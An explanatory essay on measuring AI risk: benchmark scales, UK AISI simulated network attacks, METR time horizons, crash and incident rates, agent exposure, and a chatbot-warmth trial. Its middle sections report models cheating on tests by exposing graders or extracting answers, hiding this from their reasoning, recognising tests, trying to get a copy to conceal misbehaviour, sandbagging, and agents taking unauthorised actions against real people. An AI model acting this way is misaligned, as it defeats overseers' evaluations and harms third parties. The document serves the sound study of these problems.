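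Most benchmarks for unsafe behaviour don't measure how severe a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count every failure equally. On such a benchmark, a model that fails 4% of the prompts by being rude scores worse than one that fails 1% by explaining how to make a poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for the distinctions.

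Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function from the score for existential risk. A computer finds the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test.

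Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, o1-mini's at 2.16 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. On an invented benchmark with α = 4 and D = 2, the formula predicts scores of 17%, 65% and 93%. The two capability gains are nearly equal, but the second raises the score much less because there are few tasks left that GPT-5 can't do.

The index is an interval scale at best. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match also leaves the scores unchanged, so the data can't determine the unit either. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, using the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande as the reference. GPT-5's number is 1.7 times GPT-4's, but the ratio would be only 1.09 if the zero were 10 units lower.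 The equal spacing of the units also depends on the assumed S-curve.

They also relate the index to the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the human completion time of tasks that an AI agent finishes successfully half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run. The fitted relationship is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

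and it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. One extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40.

The form of the risk function depends on whether hazard is measured by the time horizon or the index. If harm is proportional to the time horizon, it grows exponentially with the index, and if harm is linear in the index, it grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Two analysts using different measures could therefore agree about every model's harm and still disagree about whether the function is linear.

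A single capability score also does not show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues find that Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A developer could improve a model's hacking ability while barely changing its score on a general index.

### A simulated network attack

A test that resembles the harm should be more informative about hacking than a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there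 is no penalty for setting off alarms.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Published counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's original figure of 2 in 10, while AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The post also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 6 times in 10 and a second range, Cooling Tower, 3 times in 10.

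The last column below gives the range of true success rates compatible with each count (exact binomial intervals at 95% confidence).

| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, original count | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later count | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
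| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The discrepancy for GPT-5.5 is small compared with the uncertainty in either count. Even the apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 would happen about 37% of the time. Some risk models use results like these to set the probability that an attack succeeds. If that probability could be 7% or 65%, the model's output is uncertain by a factor of nine, even before accounting for its other assumptions.

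The average number of steps uses more of the data, but the steps aren't equal units. Getting from step 11 to step 12 may be harder than completing the first ten combined. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The average also hides variation between attempts. The first Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps over ten attempts, but three of those were complete 32-step attacks and the other seven averaged about 18. Step counts also don't measure harm, since an attacker who gets 18 steps into a network may leave with nothing or with the customer database, depending on what is there.

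### The attacker's budget

Results also depend on how many tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of three of the five models they analysed on this range were still rising at that limit. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had levelled off at a low score, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one. AISI reports elsewhere that about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

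No single correction would adjust scores for the token budget, because the effect of a larger budget varies by test. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on a set of hard mathematics problems, scores rose by about 12 percentage points, but nearly doubling a budget of 16 million on a software benchmark added only 0.3 points. Newer models also tend to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate how much models have improved.

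McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting capability as a curve over token budgets. That seems right for measuring hazard, because a state agency can afford the largest budgets and a teenager perhaps only the smallest. But tokens are a poor measure of what an attacker spends, because prices vary so much between models. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can also try more than once. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, although on a real network the first failure might alert the owner.

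### The harder range

AISI then spent five months on a better-defended network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts in results published on 1 December 2026, which suggests a true success rate above about 74% on this range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run.

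The institute calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That fairly describes the models' capability, since better tools or a larger budget might help them. The results are a less reliable floor for success against real companies, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials. A misconfigured router also let the model reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines, and the range had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders.

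In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. A model's success rate on the simulated network could therefore be higher or lower than its success rate against a given company.

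It is hard to fit a curve to the Zero Energy results because every model scored either 0% or 100%. The scores place the range's difficulty somewhere between the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, but they do not show how steeply success rises between them. AISI had also been unable to predict the results on this new range from those on The Last Ones.

### Eleven hours or 270

The time horizon is more plausibly a ratio scale than the other capability measures, since eight hours is twice as long as four. But longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. Typing in a stolen password takes a person about ten seconds and can do more harm than ten hours of reformatting a spreadsheet.

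The horizon has also become difficult to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On some tasks, the model hid code in its submissions to expose the tests METR would use to mark them. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

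| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post under a non-disclosure agreement, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

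The scoring rule affects any risk estimate based on the horizon. If harm is proportional to the horizon, counting cheats as successes instead of failures raises the estimate at least 24-fold. If harm is proportional to the square of the horizon, the estimate rises about 570-fold. If harm begins only at a horizon of 50 hours, the estimate is zero when cheats count as failures and above zero when they count as successes. The ranking of models can also change. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the normal rule, and an order of magnitude higher if cheats count as successes.

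Running the tests more often wouldn't settle which rule is right, because that depends on the harm in question. A student who breaks into the school office to steal the answers has shown that he can break in, but not that he knows any chemistry. Similarly, METR's normal rule makes sense for estimating whether a model can do a week of software engineering, but someone worried about models escaping restrictions would want to count the cheating.

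Tests also run out of hard tasks, which researchers call saturation. AISI calculates its own time horizons for hacking, at an 80% success rate, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take a human eight hours or more on every attempt. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show whether the model would start to fail at 15 hours or at 150.

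### Capability and propensity

Cheating spoils a measurement of capability, but the rate of cheating measures a propensity, which is how often a system does a given thing under stated conditions. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it. None of the models in its hacking tests had instructions to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for those tests from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so an analyst can't infer one from the other.

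Capability and propensity both matter for harm that nobody intends. Suppose one model attempts a forbidden action in 14% of its tasks and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, while another attempts it in 8% and succeeds in half. The first model succeeds in 1.4% of all its tasks and the second in 4%. Improving the second model's skill could make it more dangerous even if it attempted the action slightly less often. In deliberate misuse, the attacker supplies the motive, and the propensity that matters is how often the model agrees to help.

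A propensity is a rate with a true zero and a clear unit, so it has a better scale type than the capability index. Its weakness is that it is measured only under stated conditions. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a rate from hacking tests may not apply to a model that answers customers' emails. A rate of rule-breaking also doesn't show how serious the violations are.

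Some hazards measured in AI systems are serious. AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a separate exercise meant to compare two ranges, which according to AISI involved seven models and 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

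### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI's incident reports describe the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In one of AISI's experiments, an agent inside a sealed test environment identified the organisation running it and the human operator. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and often left it out of their written reasoning.

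Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers see misbehaviour in 1% of tests. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, they see 0.1% and report a tenfold improvement, although the model still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks. METR has a similar worry, and says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less. It finds GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse.

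Capability tests are vulnerable too, because a model could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. This would bias a capability estimate downwards, as a small token budget does. Undetected cheating biases it upwards, and these errors may not cancel out.

### Calibrating an imperfect indicator

An indicator can be useful without a natural unit. A credit score of 700 has no more physical meaning than a capability score of 2.65, but lenders can look up how many people with a score of 700 failed to repay. Capability scores could be used the same way, even on an ordinal scale, if somebody recorded how much harm occurred at each level.

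Yu and colleagues propose combining a benchmark's failure rate with how often the dangerous prompts occur in real use. They show that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk by this measure. After adding assumptions about severity, they estimate a medium-sized platform's annual liability at around $10,000. The method makes its assumptions explicit, but it does not check the dollar estimate against any platform's actual losses.

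To calibrate a cyber range, researchers would have to fix conditions such as the model version, budget, tools and treatment of cheating. They could afford to measure performance on the range precisely, since estimating a success rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 runs, or roughly $54,000 at the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. It would be harder to measure the real-world outcome that the scores are meant to predict, such as the share of attacks that succeed against defended company networks whose owners have agreed to the test. Researchers would need that figure for several models, including some that succeed only part of the time, and would then have to predict the result for a model they hadn't used in the fit. When a range saturates, they would need models with intermediate scores on both the old range and its replacement to relate scores on one to scores on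 the other.

Such a calibration would be most reliable for models like those already tested. A lender can check a score of 700 against last year's borrowers with the same score. But a new frontier model often scores higher than any model whose effects anyone has had time to observe. To estimate its harm, an analyst has to extend the curve relating scores to harm beyond the data, which requires knowing the curve's form.

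## Measuring exposure to AI systems

From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's self-driving cars had 89 crashes in the United States that were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Cars from its rival Cruise had 50. Both counts come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own research. These counts don't show whose cars were safer, because Cruise, unlike Waymo, did not publish how many miles its cars drove without a human driver.

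A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. For most other harms from AI, the number to divide by is missing. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting a larger share of failures, or twice as many systems may be in use. Each explanation calls for a different policy. He considers driving the one field of AI where this problem largely doesn't exist.

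### Crashes per million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to the company, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% lower, at about three compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts its finding that the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

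The human rate is harder to establish than Waymo's. Companies must report their cars' crashes to federal regulators, but human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. To estimate the human rate, Waymo starts from police records, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%. Location makes a bigger difference than that adjustment. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a mile isn't a uniform unit of exposure even for cars.

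Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Institute, dealt with the difference in reporting another way in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged that at most 22% were worth reporting to the police. In the main comparison, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles, and human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

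Critics also object to the choice of human drivers used for comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that the average includes distracted people in old cars, so the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars accounts for little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects instead that combined figures can understate unusual failures and traffic jams.

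Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate Waymo would have had only about three.

### Users, actions or permissions

People use general-purpose AI for so many purposes that no single unit can do the job of the mile. Each of the obvious candidates leaves something out:

| Unit | Useful for | What it leaves out |
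|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm to the people who use the system | How much they use it, and victims who never do |
| Conversations | Harm from a single bad answer | Harm that builds up over months |
| Tokens | Total use, which developers already meter | Content (a long summary outweighs a short threat) |
| Actions | Mistakes by agents | The difference between reading a file and deleting it |
| Agent-hours | Time spent working without supervision | How much the agent does in an hour |
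| Permissions | How far one failure could spread | How often the agent uses them |

The choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that books travel and pays bills. In its second year incidents triple, while the number of users grows 1.5-fold and the number of actions tenfold:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Users | 1 million | 1.5 million | × 1.5 |
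| Agent actions | 10 million | 100 million | × 10 |
| Incidents per million users | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Incidents per million actions | 10 | 3 | × 0.3 |

The incident rate per user has doubled, while the rate per action has fallen by 70%. Both can be true because the agent now takes 6.7 times as many actions for each user, and 6.7 × 0.3 is about 2. An engineer checking whether the agent has become more reliable should look at the rate per action, provided the new actions are of the same kind as the old ones. A customer deciding whether to use the agent should care more about the rate per user. An emergency service that handles the incidents needs the total, which has tripled.

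Using a past rate to predict future incidents also assumes a form for the risk function, since a constant rate per user means harm is proportional to users. If users double in the third year and actions triple, the rate per user predicts 600 incidents and the rate per action predicts 900. A curve where incidents grow roughly as the square root of actions also fits both years, and it predicts about 510. Two years of data aren't enough to determine which of these forms is right.

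Santoro finds the same difficulty in hospitals, where one could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient visit that involved AI. Suppose ten patients come to harm in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 5,000 visits. The rate is 10 per million outputs, 200 per million decisions or 2,000 per million visits, depending on what is counted. Santoro thinks hospitals could count the decisions if their record systems flagged them, but adds that even a well-measured rate wouldn't show that AI had caused the harm.

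Companies can also choose a denominator that makes their systems look safer. A bank could make a faulty fraud detector look safe by dividing the detector's errors by all the bank's payments, including millions it never checked. Srivastava guards against this by separating a business's total exposure from the part that AI influenced. He also measures extra loss against a stated baseline without the system. A developer's release terms also affect exposure because they determine who can use a model, and some models of misuse include them as a multiplier.

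### Developers' estimates and incident reports

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, so the same problem looks seven times rarer when measured per message than per weekly user.

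These people showed signs of a crisis, but many of them would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. The weekly share also doesn't give the yearly total, which would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week and about 29 million if they were different people each week.

Anthropic has used conversations as the unit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Anthropic researchers and co-authors, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Comparing that rate with OpenAI's weekly shares of users requires knowing how many conversations each person has and whether the worrying ones come from a few people or many.

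Other evidence has no denominator. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, The Human Line Project, had collected through a form on its website. People described harm to their own mental health in 95 of them and harm to a relative, partner or friend in most of the others. The researchers identified likely delusions in 102 reports, and four reports mentioned a death by suicide. The reports are good evidence of what such a crisis can look like, but Morrin and colleagues say they don't show how common the problem is or whether chatbots caused it.

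Of the 185 reports, 126 involved ChatGPT and 15 involved Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters. ChatGPT may have more reports simply because it has more users (Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million a week), so the counts don't show that it is more dangerous. The 126 reports were gathered over six months, while OpenAI's estimate is 560,000 people a week. Both figures could be far from the number of people ChatGPT has harmed, because OpenAI's includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT and the reports include only people who found the form and filled it in.

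Timing is just as hard to interpret. Most of the harms with a reported date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too eager to agree with users. But Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain this pattern, and the form only opened in August 2025, which probably favoured recent cases.

Larger collections have similar gaps. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the database over more than ten years. Teoh and colleagues found 977 in federal records covering three and a half years. The two sources define incidents differently, but news reports clearly don't cover every minor crash.

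Abraham and colleagues could divide the vehicle incidents by miles driven in California. For deepfakes they had no such figure, so they counted the "stars" that people had given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every two years. A star works like a bookmark, so it shows that somebody took an interest in the software but not how many fake videos that person made, if any. They accept that their measures of exposure are imperfect and conclude that statistical models alone can't determine the risk. They suggest that experts use the data to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established, much as health agencies classify the phases of an epidemic.

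### Many sessions with one model

Even when the rate per session is known, the risk depends on how many sessions there are and whether they fail independently. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one session in a million. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of failure in each.

| Sessions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
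|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a million sessions produce one failure on average, any given million has a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. As sessions increase, the chance of at least one failure follows almost the same curve as one-hit infections and flattens near 100%, while the expected number of failures keeps rising in proportion to the number of sessions. A developer who tracked only the chance of a failure would see almost no difference between ten million sessions and a hundred million, although the second would produce ten times as many failures on average.

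Sessions with the same model can share a fault. In the extreme case, each new version of the chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of a defect that makes every session fail. The expected number of failures in a million sessions is still one, but almost every version causes none, and the rare defective one causes a million. In a milder case, a version has a 1% chance of a defect that makes one session in 10,000 fail. The expected number of failures is again 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1, but 99 versions in 100 cause none and the defective one causes about 100.

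The average doesn't show whether harm is spread over time or happens all at once, as with the boat that could lose one person or all twenty. A town's hospital can treat one poisoning a month for years but may not have enough beds for a hundred in one night. A record without failures is also evidence only about the version that produced it, because the next version has its own 1% chance of having the defect.

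### How far an agent can reach

An agent that has only ever sent three emails may have access to a company's whole customer database, so a count of its actions understates what it could damage. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, address this with a formula from banking. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views.) A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan as

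expected loss = probability of default × share lost × exposure at default

where exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes when the payments stop. With a 2% chance of default, a 40% loss and $50,000 owed, the expected loss is $400. Nagaraj and Lee's version for agents is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Severity then has to mean the harm per record or per dollar, because otherwise the analyst counts the size of the incident twice.

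Banks count part of a customer's unused credit as exposure, because a customer in trouble may well draw more of it. If a customer has drawn $20,000 of a $100,000 limit and the bank counts half of the unused credit, the exposure is $60,000. An AI agent likewise has permissions it never normally uses, and an attacker may be able to activate them or use them to obtain more. Suppose an agent opens 200 customer records a day but its login works for 100,000. Its exposure is at least 100,000 records, plus anything that passwords stored in them would unlock. The company can reduce that exposure by restricting the login, without changing the model or losing users. But if an agent can extend its own access, its exposure isn't fixed.

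Nagaraj and Lee apply the formula for repeated sessions to the steps of a single task to find the probability of a harmful action. In their simulated example, an agent has a 0.4% chance of taking a financially harmful action at each step, which gives a 4.7% chance over a 12-step task. Doubling the number of steps to 24 raises the chance to 9.2%, slightly less than double, although they describe the increase as more than proportional to the number of steps.

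An attack on the simulated agent makes every factor worse. The chance of harm rises to 18% per step, or 91% over 12 steps. The share of the damage that the company cannot undo rises from 15% to 75%, and the blast radius grows 2.5-fold. Multiplying these changes raises the expected harm about 240-fold. Because the factors rise together, multiplying their averages underestimates the expected loss, as it did for the factory workers. In the simulation, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these inputs for illustration and describe estimating real ones as an unsolved problem.

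Banks can estimate default rates from decades of loans to similar borrowers. Harmful actions by AI agents are rarer, and attackers change their methods when defenders learn to stop them, so last year's rate may not apply. A loan also has a written limit, but a company may not know everything its agent could reach. Banks hold capital to absorb bad years, which works because a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss. No reserve can make leaked medical records private again, and a leaked record has no accepted dollar value. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only effective control for irreversible harm is to make the action impossible.

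Banks also rely on diversification, since a thousand borrowers rarely all default together. Agents that run on the same model may all fail together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a company needs a reserve of $2,245 for a single agent to cover losses that it can recover from. The reserve per agent falls to $153 in a fleet of 256 agents that fail independently, but only to $782 if all 256 share one model. A company that treated agents sharing a model as independent would set aside only about a fifth of what it needed.

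## Experiments that measure people's response to AI

A company can count its chatbot's conversations, but it can't tell from the count whether they left anyone worse off. To find out, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system, or to none, and compare how the groups fare. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot heavily may already differ from people who don't. In one such experiment, researchers varied a single trait of a chatbot in steps, much as a toxicologist varies a dose.

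### Setting the dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that act as if they want a relationship with the user. These chatbots joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and confide more as the weeks pass. At the other extreme, relationship-avoiding chatbots are cold and formal.

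The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it written instructions, but a user can undo them by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers collected about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. A computer then searched for a list of numbers, v, that makes warm replies more probable when added to the activations and cold replies more probable when subtracted. During a conversation, the activations at one layer become

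steered activations = normal activations + λ × v

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model gets one full copy of the vector, and at λ = −1 it has one copy taken away. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual. In simulated conversations where users asked for a change of manner, the steered model's warmth moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions moved by about four.

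In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at doses from −1.5 to 1.5, and their ratings of warmth and sociability rose linearly with λ. The model stayed coherent, but it did worse on standard tests at the two extremes, so the main trials used only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

λ has two weaknesses as a measure of dose that the gray, used for radiation, does not. First, its zero is the ordinary manner of one model, Llama 3.1, so λ is at best an interval scale, and λ = 1 is not twice as warm as λ = 0.5. Second, the vector changes more than warmth. The model's sycophancy score (how much it tells users what they want to hear) rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects may come from flattery. The scale can still be related to real products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as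 Llama at λ = 0.28.

### Curves that turn down

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults and assigned each to one of the five doses. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional topics and half about government policy. Kirk and colleagues fitted linear, quadratic and cubic curves to each outcome and kept the best fit.

The middle column below shows the average at the two warm doses minus the average at the two cold doses. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

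| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Response to dose |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No significant difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
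| Comfort in sharing personal matters | +2.5 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Peaks at a moderately warm dose |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | Curved |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Straight line |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | No significant difference |
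| Social health | +0.04 SD | No significant difference |

Most of these curves eventually fall, whereas the standard dose-response curves in toxicology rise or level off. People grew most attached at λ = 0.5 and less so at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life puts them off. The effect of making a chatbot warmer therefore depends on how warm it already is. Moving a typical 2025 model from 0.28 to 0.5 would probably increase attachment, and going on to 1 would reduce it again. An analyst who fitted a straight line would wrongly predict that the second change also increases attachment.

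The fitted curves are only a rough guide to where the peak lies. The trial had no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5. A cubic curve has four adjustable constants and can pass close to almost any five averages. It also rises or falls without limit outside the tested range, so it can't predict the effect of a chatbot warmer than λ = 1.

Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. The rate was highest at the moderately warm dose but also raised at the coldest one, so the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly on average.

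### Repeating the dose

The effect of dose changed with repetition. In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm ones had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, and faster at higher doses. In the fitted model, the gap between λ = −1 and λ = 1 widened by about 3.7 points from the first week to the fourth, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.045).

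In the statistical model, the dose-response curve could tilt over time, but its curvature could not change. A tilt also moves the peak, towards colder doses for engagement and towards warmer ones for sadness. But the model would miss other changes, such as people getting used to the chatbots at both extremes. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Extending a straight line through the four weeks would predict that sadness keeps growing for years in people who aren't about to lose theirs, and nothing in the trial supports that.

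A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session. They came from the same pool, but people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so differences in the results could have causes other than the number of sessions. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in the month-long trial as in the single-session trial, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the latter. In the single-session trial, the dose had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about AI consciousness or their interest in AI companions. But those participants answered about a month after their only conversation, while participants in the month-long trial answered right after their last one. The difference could come from repetition or from how recent the conversation was.

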